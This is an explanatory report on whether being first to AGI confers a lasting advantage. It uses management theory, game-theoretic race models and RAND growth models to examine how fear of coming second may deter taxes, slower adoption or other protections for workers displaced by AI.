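# First-mover advantage in the race to AGI and how it shapes national and corporate responses to economic disruption

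## What it would mean to be first to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all the economically valuable work that people can do. A small number of companies, the best known of them American and Chinese, are trying to build it and competing to own the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many people in these companies, and in the governments behind them, believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain something large and lasting that the runner-up will not. Management scholars call the general idea first-mover advantage, and they were debating it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

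The belief matters outside the industry too. A government that fears coming second may hesitate to tax AI or slow it down, even while AI is putting its citizens out of work.

### A race with no marked finish

Calling a company or country the first to reach AGI assumes that someone could tell when AGI had arrived. Definitions differ, and a system could meet one years before it meets another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek uses the term for systems that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models in ten areas of cognition with tests adapted from human psychology. On that scale, OpenAI's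 GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory a major weakness.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an AI Snake Oil essay sceptical of the whole notion of AGI, points out that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of any machine. For instance, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could settle the question.

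Events in September 2026 supported the sceptics on this point at least. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reported that one Google executive dates AGI to the first large language models, while a veteran of the field denies that today's systems qualify because they need the whole internet to learn what they know.

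OpenAI once had a contractual reason to specify what counted as AGI, because some terms of its agreement with Microsoft depended on it. In April 2026 the two companies announced, in *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the end of the "AGI clause". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports Brockman's comment that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

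The race is still real, but this changes what kind of race it is. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish a race to an endpoint from a "perpetual R&D race", in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody finishes. They thought the case for an endpoint was speculative, since it requires discontinuous or extremely fast progress. A developer that is a week behind the winner loses a race with an endpoint, but in a perpetual race it can keep competing.

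The first developer to train a system may not be the first to sell it or to get it into wide use. Business research usually counts from the first commercial product. That convention fits AI poorly. Within days of the Astra launch, for example, OpenAI disclosed a mathematical result from an internal model more capable than the one it was selling. It therefore makes sense to define "first to AGI" relative to a purpose, since the capability that matters to an army may differ from the one that matters to an insurance company. The first mover is whoever first reaches the capability that matters for the prize in question, and a follower is whoever reaches it later.

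### Where a first mover's advantage comes from

*First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) set out the framework still used to study the subject. Their later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), describes a first-mover advantage as what a firm gains from having entered a new market early. That gain is hard to separate from other causes of success. A firm may do well because it is better run, larger or luckier than its rivals, and being better run may be why it entered first. Isolating the value of being early would require knowing what the same firm would have earned had it come second. Lieberman and Montgomery therefore recommend suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a mechanism that could produce it.

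Technological leadership is one of the three sources of first-mover advantage that Lieberman and Montgomery named. The pioneer starts practising sooner, and practice lowers its costs and improves its product. It may also win a patent or keep its methods secret. In AI the equivalent is research: training methods, the unpublished lessons of failed experiments, and the models themselves, which a developer can use to help build the next model. If that help became strong enough for each advance to speed up the next, the result would be an intelligence explosion, and technological leadership would be worth far more than it is in an ordinary industry. Short of that, leadership is hard to keep where technology moves quickly, as Lieberman and Montgomery caution, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog.

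Another mechanism is early control of scarce resources. A pioneer can buy up raw materials or good locations before others want them. Askell and colleagues suggest hardware, data and research talent as the AI equivalents, and electric power for data centres also belongs on the list. It is unclear how much this control helps. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* concludes that such preemption seldom confers a large advantage in practice, despite its appeal in theory. Unlike good locations, chips also become outdated as better ones appear, so a developer that corners the supply this year must do it again in a few years.

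The last of the three mechanisms is switching costs. A hospital that has trained its staff on one developer's system, connected its records to it and checked its security would have to pay for all of that again to change supplier. A rival must then be better or cheaper by at least that amount. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. One person's chatbot subscription does little for another's, but outside programmers may prefer to build for the system with the most customers, which would have a similar effect. User data can also help if the developer can train on them, though this is closer to the pioneer's head start in experience than to a network effect.

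### What the follower gets

Followers also have advantages, and Lieberman and Montgomery think these are often stronger than the leader's. A follower can watch the leader spend money on approaches that fail. It can wait until the industry has settled on a standard design and buyers have learned what the product is for. Meanwhile, the leader may be stuck with equipment it has already paid for, or hesitate to launch something better because it would reduce its existing sales. Askell and colleagues add that a follower can see what regulators decide before it commits.

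Followers can copy AI advances quickly because researchers change employers and publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Followers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its ability cheaply. The term "diffusion" covers all of these, as well as the slower spread of technology through trade, learning and everyday adoption.

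A rough calculation shows how much a follower can save by waiting. Korinek cites an estimate that algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year, and notes that chips have roughly doubled in efficiency every two years. If a follower matches the leader's system one year later, using the improved algorithms, it needs 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of the computation. Each unit of computation costs about 70 percent of what the leader paid, so the total cost is about 28 percent of the original. Faster progress makes the discount bigger. But the follower has only matched what the leader could do a year ago, and the leader has presumably improved its system since then. Whether the later, cheaper system is good enough depends on whether customers need the best one available.

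### From a lead to domination

People who talk about winning the AI race tend to shift between four different claims. In a hypothetical race, Castor, a developer in one country, reaches AGI in January, and Pollux, a developer in another, reaches it in September.

Castor has a *lead* of eight months, though a lead could also be measured in capability. The lead alone does not mean that Castor will make money. If Castor spends those months on safety tests and Pollux then undercuts it on price, no one will have profited from the lead.

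Now suppose that Castor signs up several hundred hospitals and banks in the spring. Two years later the two systems are equally good, but Castor still has most of the customers because switching would cost them more than it would save. Castor has a *first-mover advantage*. It still benefits from having once been ahead, and may do so for years, even while Pollux continues to compete.

A *decisive economic advantage* is stronger. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines it by a state of competition in which gaps widen and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. Castor spends its profits on more chips, which yield a better system, which brings in more profits. Its lead grows from eight months to twelve and then twenty, until nothing Pollux can afford would close the gap. The lead must be growing to qualify, so a lead of three months might be the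 beginning of a decisive economic advantage if it is growing, but even a lead of twenty months is not one if it is shrinking. In RAND's modelling, the lead can grow or shrink, depending on how strong the feedback is.

The last kind of advantage is *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. With it, Castor, or the government that controls it, could disarm every opponent and nobody could prevent it. Economic dominance alone is not enough, since Pollux's country might be much poorer and still have nuclear missiles. Decisive strategic advantage could also come before economic dominance. Askell and colleagues, drawing on Bostrom, note that if development were extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, so one company could get far ahead in strategically important areas. For example,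 an intelligence explosion in February might give Castor's government this superiority before Castor had billed any customers.

AI Snake Oil rejects this last possibility. It argues that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private firms, so secrets will leak. It also argues that capability, the capacity to solve a task, differs from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. The first argument depends on how fast rivals can copy the leader. If they need six months to catch up and the leader can do something irreversible in that time, the leak comes too late. The disagreement is mainly about how much a leader could do with a short lead, and the history of slower technologies can settle only part of it.

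### Three races and their prizes

Developers race to build the most capable AI systems. States race to have such systems under their own jurisdiction. Ordinary firms, such as insurers, retailers and law practices, race to adopt AI before their competitors do. The contestants in these three races want different things and can win or lose separately, though newspapers treat the three as one race.

For a developer, the main prize is profit. The company that appears to lead also attracts investment and talent, which gives companies a reason to announce AGI whether or not they have it. For a state, the prize may include military leverage, tax revenue and influence over technical standards, since the country whose systems everyone already uses has a good chance of writing the rules for them. Even a government that doesn't want to dominate others may want to be first for its own security, because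 it fears what a rival would do in that position, and the rival may reason the same way.

How hard a country or company should race to AGI depends on the prize gap, the difference between what the first to reach it receives and what the second receives. If the first gets 100 and the second gets 95, a contestant loses little by being cautious and coming second. If the second gets 5, it loses a lot, even though the top prize is the same. Fear of coming second widens the perceived gap as effectively as desire for the top prize does.

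Among ordinary firms, the prize is lower costs or a better product than a competitor's. That advantage may not last long, because the competitor can usually rent the same model from the same developer. But if people do lose their jobs, most would lose them because of competition among these firms. This competition may also decide the contest between states. AI Snake Oil, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that the outcome among great powers depends on which country spreads a technology through its economy most effectively, not on which one invents it. On that view, a country could be first to AGI and still lose to one whose hospitals and factories made better use of it.

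### Why the race might shape the response to lost jobs

Economic disruption, as the term applies here, means job loss, falling wages, a shrinking tax base and concentrated wealth caused by AI. Korinek shows with a small piece of algebra why AGI might bring it about. In the industrial economy, output is

Y = A·F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital and L is human labour. Capital and technology grew quickly while labour did not, so labour was the bottleneck, and both output and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. With AGI the formula becomes

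Y = A·F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, meaning computation and robots. The plus sign carries the argument. Machines can now stand in for people one for one, and firms can build as many as they like, so labour stops being scarce and loses the special position that had raised its pay. Output grows faster than ever while more of it goes to whoever owns the machines. Governments that live on taxes from wages collect less.

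This assumes that machines substitute perfectly for people, and that robots able to do any physical job follow soon after AGI. AI Snake Oil argues that such a sudden change is unlikely because adoption takes decades and people move to tasks not yet automated. A slower change would still hurt some workers, but it would give governments more time to respond.

A state can respond by taxing AI or requiring firms to introduce it gradually. It can also set up a public wealth fund, which holds company shares and spends the returns on citizens or pays them out directly. A company can sign a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away a set share of profits above a very high threshold. Rich countries can practise benefit sharing, which means using the gains from AI to give other countries money, technical help or access to the technology.

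Any of these measures may slow a contestant down. A tax leaves developers less to spend on chips, and slower adoption means fewer customers and less to learn from them. Profits given away can't fund the next model. A contestant that makes these sacrifices may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The hypothesis is therefore that *a government or firm that fears coming second will hold back from measures that would cushion or share the effects of disruption, even if it would have adopted them without a race.* Ordinary firms face a similar pressure when keeping staff means charging more than a competitor that has laid off its own.

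This reasoning extends Askell and colleagues' argument that competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety and responsible development. They count joblessness among the harms that responsible developers ought to consider. They also concede that the competitive pressure weakens if there is little advantage in being first. But a government that believes coming second would be ruinous will act on that belief, even if the advantage turns out to be illusory.

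Some evidence already appears to support this hypothesis. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the American government under both Biden and Trump has used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push its firms ahead in the race to AGI. But inaction is ambiguous evidence, because governments also fail to act when companies lobby them, when they dislike taxes, or when they do not expect job losses. The hypothesis is useful only if fear of rivals explains something that these other motives do not. If it does, governments should be most restrained when a rival is close behind, for example, and policies that do not slow AI development should pass more easily than policies that do.

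Some responses to economic disruption might even help a contestant go faster. Workers who expect to share in the gains have less reason to resist new machines, and putting a technology to use requires retraining workers. If the race between states is a race to adopt the technology, a government that neglects its displaced workers in order to win may be slowing itself down.

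## Game theory: how the size of the prize drives the race

If fear of a rival keeps a government from taxing or slowing AI, that fear should grow with how much the government would lose by coming second. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes this idea precise. A game has players, choices, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as it often is in models of the AGI race.

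### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the model on which much of the later work is based. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

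Enmity, e, is the gap between the winner's payoff of 1 and everyone else's payoff of 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred, because a team that expected to get nothing for coming second would behave the same way as one that hated its rivals.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, the prize gap multiplied by the chance that the AI works. On the other side of the ledger, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

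s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the prize gap raises safety to 1. With five teams, halving the gap only reduces the probability of disaster from 80 percent to 60 percent, and the gap would have to fall to 0.2 to remove the danger. A high μ also helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by being reckless.

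The lead matters once teams can see each other's capability. Suppose the best team leads the next by Δ and chooses safety s, and the prize gap is e. The runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e), or overtake it by being more reckless, which is worth slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking stops being attractive when s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI is only 20 percent safe if the prize gap is 1, but completely safe if the gap is 0.2. A leader can therefore be careful without being overtaken if its lead is large or the prize gap is small.

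Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. In the two-team example with a gap of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds. A leader takes more precautions when it learns that its rival is far behind and fewer when it learns that its rival is close, and in this model the second effect is larger on average.

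### One prize for the winner, another for the follower

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, assigns separate values to developing AGI first and to adopting it later. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology afterwards. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either or both accelerate, each country also loses c, which covers misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers.

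Consider a country whose rival has chosen the baseline. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second. It therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The prize gap, A − B, is on the left, and the size of either prize alone doesn't matter. If both A and B increase by 1,000, neither country changes its decision.

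When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. When the gap is too small for the inequality to hold, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the damage c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country that holds back cannot prevent the damage and only worsens its own odds. This is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does, so restraint depends on each trusting the other to hold back.

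### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a study. The first country to reach AGI receives 100 and the follower receives 20. If both countries make equal effort, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Each country suffers expected damage of 20 if one accelerates and 30 if both do. Assuming greater damage when both accelerate departs from the RAND model, though Abraham and colleagues suggest it as an extension.

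If both countries show restraint, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80 percent of 100 plus 20 percent of 20, minus 20 for the damage, which is 64. Its rival can expect 16. If both accelerate, the odds are even again, and each can expect 60 minus 30, which is 30. Accelerating is therefore better whether the rival shows restraint (64 rather than 60) or accelerates (30 rather than 16). So both accelerate, and each can expect half of what it would get if both showed restraint.

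The table repeats the calculation for larger follower's prizes, with everything else the same.

| Expected payoff to a country when | Follower gets 20 | Follower gets 50 | Follower gets 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both show restraint | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| it accelerates alone | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| it shows restraint alone | 16 | 40 | 64 |
| both accelerate | 30 | 45 | 60 |

With a follower's prize of 80, each country does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. Restraint earns 90 instead of 76 against a restrained rival, and 64 instead of 60 against an accelerating one. The countries therefore don't need a treaty or trust to hold back. The technology is as dangerous as before and the winner still gets 100, but a country now loses less by coming second.

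A follower's prize of 50 makes the race a coordination game, in which a country should show restraint only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. With a follower's prize of 40, it would need to be 80 percent confident, and with 60, only 20 percent. Between the extremes, the smaller the gap between the winner's and follower's prizes, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will show restraint.

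Governments act on what they believe the gap to be. If the follower would receive 80 but both governments believe it would receive 20, both will accelerate. Each then gets 60 when it could have had 90. They may never discover the mistake, because each sees the other racing, just as it expected.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The label matters because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would break an agreement to slow down even if it were sure the other would keep it, whereas in a coordination game that assurance would be enough for both to keep it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a coordination game. They reason that a technology powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also make the race for it extremely dangerous, through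 war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. In RAND's notation, whatever makes A − B very large also makes c very large. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list this as a limitation of their model.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive, and the countries only influence who gets it and how dangerous it is. In the essay's model, if neither side builds it, nobody gets it and nothing changes. Suppose that building it causes a catastrophe with probability p, that winning is worth W, and that a catastrophe costs D. A side that builds while its rival pauses expects

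(1 − p)W − pD

This is worse than a mutual pause when p is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

That threshold does not include the payoff from losing the race, so on these assumptions a large prize gap gives neither side a reason to break a mutual pause. But a large gap still leaves a side that pauses alone much worse off, so a pause requires more trust. How much the gap matters therefore depends partly on whether leaving AGI unbuilt is a real option. The essay's conclusion also depends on whose values go into the formula. One reader replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing and death may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

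In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that a one-shot game, in which both sides choose at the same moment, leaves out how each side's choice influences the other's. They argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and so loses part of what it hoped to gain. They also warn against reading much into the numbers in a payoff table beyond how they rank the outcomes.

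### Taking turns, and watching the rival

Abraham and colleagues' second model lets the countries choose over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and both countries then collect an ordinary return on the AI they have. Each gets C if both are at the baseline pace. A country that accelerates alone gets F. If the countries must each commit to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

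[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The second bracket is the temptation from the one-shot game, and the fraction in front of it weights that temptation by how near AGI is. With the example's prizes of 100 and 20 and RAND's single damage figure set at 20, the temptation is 24 − 20 = 4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the fraction is one ninth, and a steady pace needs to earn only about 0.4 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 90 percent, the fraction is 9, and a steady pace must earn 36 more. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI is far away and ordinary products still matter.

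Countries that can react to each other can both keep to the baseline on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate for good. If AGI is distant enough, this threat sustains restraint as long as both countries do better in a round when both hold back than in one when both race. However, the model makes restraint look easier to sustain by assuming that the chance of AGI in each round is fixed, so accelerating changes who gets AGI but not how soon it arrives. If racing also brought AGI closer, there would be fewer rounds in which to punish a country for accelerating first.

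A threat of this kind also requires each side to notice what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that problem with two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival's further progress reduces those profits, and the risk of disaster continues until both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race continues at least until the point where a monopolist would stop. It ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology was fixed.

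When each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, neither wants to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. But if detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because the rival will soon see it and follow.

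### Companies that race at a loss

The race includes a handful of companies as well as two governments, and the number of competitors affects the result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

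They also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that a firm values winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and that whoever wins has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Winning then has an expected value of 80 − 200, or −120. But if the firm stays out while two others race, it still faces the 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is −200. Joining as a third equal competitor gives it a one-in-three chance of the prize and raises its expected value to about −173. Joining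 is therefore the better choice unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.6 percentage points. An executive could sincerely wish that nobody were building AGI and still decide to join the race.

Bueno de Mesquita points out that such a firm might also welcome regulation that slows everyone down. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors should slow down too, and the result can be better for all of them. This is more hopeful than RAND's prisoner's dilemma, in which a country accelerates even if its rival is certain to hold back. The results probably differ because these firms choose how fast to go, not just between two speeds, and a firm facing a slower rival needs less speed to have the same chance of winning. The commitment must be credible, though, and a company's promise to put safety first is easy to make and hard for outsiders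 to check.

In the model, limiting the computing power or other resources available to each firm always delays AGI, but it reduces the danger only above the critical market size. When there are few firms, more resources per firm make AGI safer, because developers can move quickly and still take precautions. Dziuda therefore favours combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But a merger that makes the race safer also concentrates wealth, which is one of the disruptions that governments would then have to deal with.

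### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Competition doesn't always make companies reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms choosing when to release AI systems that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing it and release it in the second. Tests catch only some dangerous systems. Release reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after the other firm enters. The two systems may share flaws because developers use similar methods.

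Another invented example shows how k can cause a race. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm with the whole market. There is a 20 percent chance that both systems are unsafe, in which case releasing one costs a firm with the whole market 5. Testing always reveals whether a system is safe. Releasing early, before testing, is worth 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, in the first period, so together the firms would earn most by testing first. But a firm that releases early while its rival waits has an 80 percent chance of holding k of the later market instead of half. If k is above 75 percent, this gain outweighs the loss of 0.2. Both firms then release untested systems, and each earns less than if both had waited.

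If k is between 62.5 and 75 percent, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Two firms that release early together share the market and the liability, so each loses only 0.1, while a firm that waits alone would lose customers. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. It is an equilibrium for both firms to wait and also for both to race, and a rumour about a competitor's launch date could move them from one to the other.

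The opposite failure is too little entry. When tests are unreliable, firms can learn whether a system is safe only from real use. If their systems are similar, each firm would prefer to let the other release first and learn from the result. This is one of the follower's advantages that Lieberman and Montgomery described, and in this model it can keep firms from releasing systems that would have been worth releasing. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms release prematurely when risk is low and enter too little when it is higher. At still higher levels of risk, no firm would release early, with or without a competitor.

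### Sabotage and pre-emption between states

States can attack a rival's programme, which companies usually can't do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by choosing sabotage whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose it.

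Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might come from AGI breakthroughs, followed by repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the threat of later punishment deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to punish it. A decisive weapon removes that threat, and a country that expects its rival to get one has a reason to strike first. Cooperation returns only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, which could give both countries an interest in preventing proliferation.

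In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Under their proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. If the threat works, it reduces the prize gap, since a leader that cannot finish its project gains little from being ahead. But it works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects and believes its rival would act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

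### Putting lost jobs into the game

The harms in these models are mainly accidents, catastrophes and wars. A small change to the RAND model extends it to economic disruption. In this version, each country chooses whether to tax AI and slow its adoption enough to protect workers, and a country that does nothing suffers damage of 15 from unemployment. Most of this damage falls on the country that made the choice, unlike the damage from a runaway AI. The other numbers are the same as in the example, with prizes of 100 and 20, and there is no other damage.

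Doing nothing raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. That is more than the 15 it loses through damage at home, so each country leaves its workers unprotected and ends up with 45 instead of 60. If the follower's prize is 80, the gap between the prizes is only 20 and the same 30 points are worth 6, so each country protects its workers whatever its rival does. Because the damage at home doesn't depend on the rival's choice, there is no size of gap at which a country would protect its workers only if it trusted its rival to do the same. With a large gap, each country would want to break an agreement to protect workers even if it knew that the other would keep it. The calculation applies only to measures that slow a country down, and only when the rival is close enough for slowing down to change the odds.

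### The number that the models assume

Calculations of this kind work out what follows if the prize gap is large, but they cannot show that it is. Abraham and colleagues examine what happens if A is much greater than B. Armstrong and colleagues do the same with e. Choi and colleagues do so with k, but also give reasons for expecting an early firm to keep more of the market. At the extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country to reach AGI effectively ends the follower's sovereignty, so the fear of coming second outweighs every other consideration. It follows easily from that premise that countries will race, but this conclusion is not evidence that the premise is true.

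Other, less obvious assumptions also widen the gap. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change that exactly one country reaches first. If the race were perpetual, the single prize A would break up into many smaller ones. They also combine the gains from developing AGI with the gains from using it, although a country could be slow to develop the technology and quick to adopt it. They acknowledge that a follower might even do better than the first mover. If B is greater than A, a country has no reason to hurry.

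The models show which facts would matter most in the race between states: how much a follower would receive, how much acceleration improves the odds of being first, and how much of the damage a country would suffer anyway. How much a follower would receive depends on whether a head start lasts, which has to be studied with growth models and evidence from the AI industry.

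## Growth models of whether a head start lasts

Economists usually expect a technological lead to shrink, because copying costs less than inventing. AGI could break that pattern if being ahead helps the leader invent faster. How much more the leader gains than the follower then depends on whether the follower can copy faster than the leader invents. If it can, it soon has most of what the leader has, but otherwise it may fall further behind for decades.

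Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a growth model to find out when an initial lead grows and when it fades. The model simulates a leader and a follower, which may be single countries or blocs of allies, over 20 years. They make no strategic choices, unlike the players in a game-theory model. Sytsma sets the size of the initial lead and the strength of each feedback, and the equations determine how the lead changes.

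### Four gaps and the feedback between them

The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy has put to work per person. The hardware gap, Δh, covers the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. The capital gap, Δκ, covers everything else that production requires, such as factories and buildings.

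Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is then

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose that better technology and wider deployment make the leader's labour twice as productive, while both countries still have the same capital per person. The income gap is 0.7 × 0.69, or about 0.49, so the leader is 62 percent richer. Higher productivity also makes new factories worth building, and once the leader has twice as much capital too, it is twice as rich. In one version of the model this investment happens at once. In the other it is gradual, and if capital wears out at 10 percent a year, half of the adjustment takes about ten years.

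Three equations govern how the gaps change:

Change in Δx per year = φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz

Change in Δz per year = ξ + λz·Δz + ρ·Δx

Change in Δh per year = ψ + λh·Δh + μ·Δy

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which consists of advantages from outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. These advantages last between 3 and 24 months before fading. After that, whether the lead lasts depends entirely on the feedback terms.

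The most important of these is λx, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative when copying outweighs the help the leader's AI gives to its own research, and positive when the leader is having an intelligence explosion that its rivals can't fully copy. At −0.2 a year, the gap halves in about 3.5 years if nothing else affects it. Because the gap is a logarithm, a leader whose technology was four times as good as its rivals' would then have technology only twice as good. At +0.1, the gap doubles in about 7 years, and the same fourfold advantage becomes sixteenfold.

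A lead can also grow when λx is negative. Developers learn from seeing their systems in use (β), and better systems attract more use (ρ). RAND calls this loop the development flywheel. If hardware is plentiful, the loop overpowers copying when

β·ρ > λx·λz

With λx and λz both at −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies quickly. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the resulting income gap but doesn't prevent it.

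Hardware complicates this, because a country can't run more AI than its chips and power supply allow. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the model slows deployment down, and developers learn only from the systems they can actually run. A chip shortage might therefore seem to help the follower. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI on it, learn more and become richer still. The term μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. When ordinary capital adjusts at once, this loop makes the lead grow if

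β·μ > λx(λh + μ)

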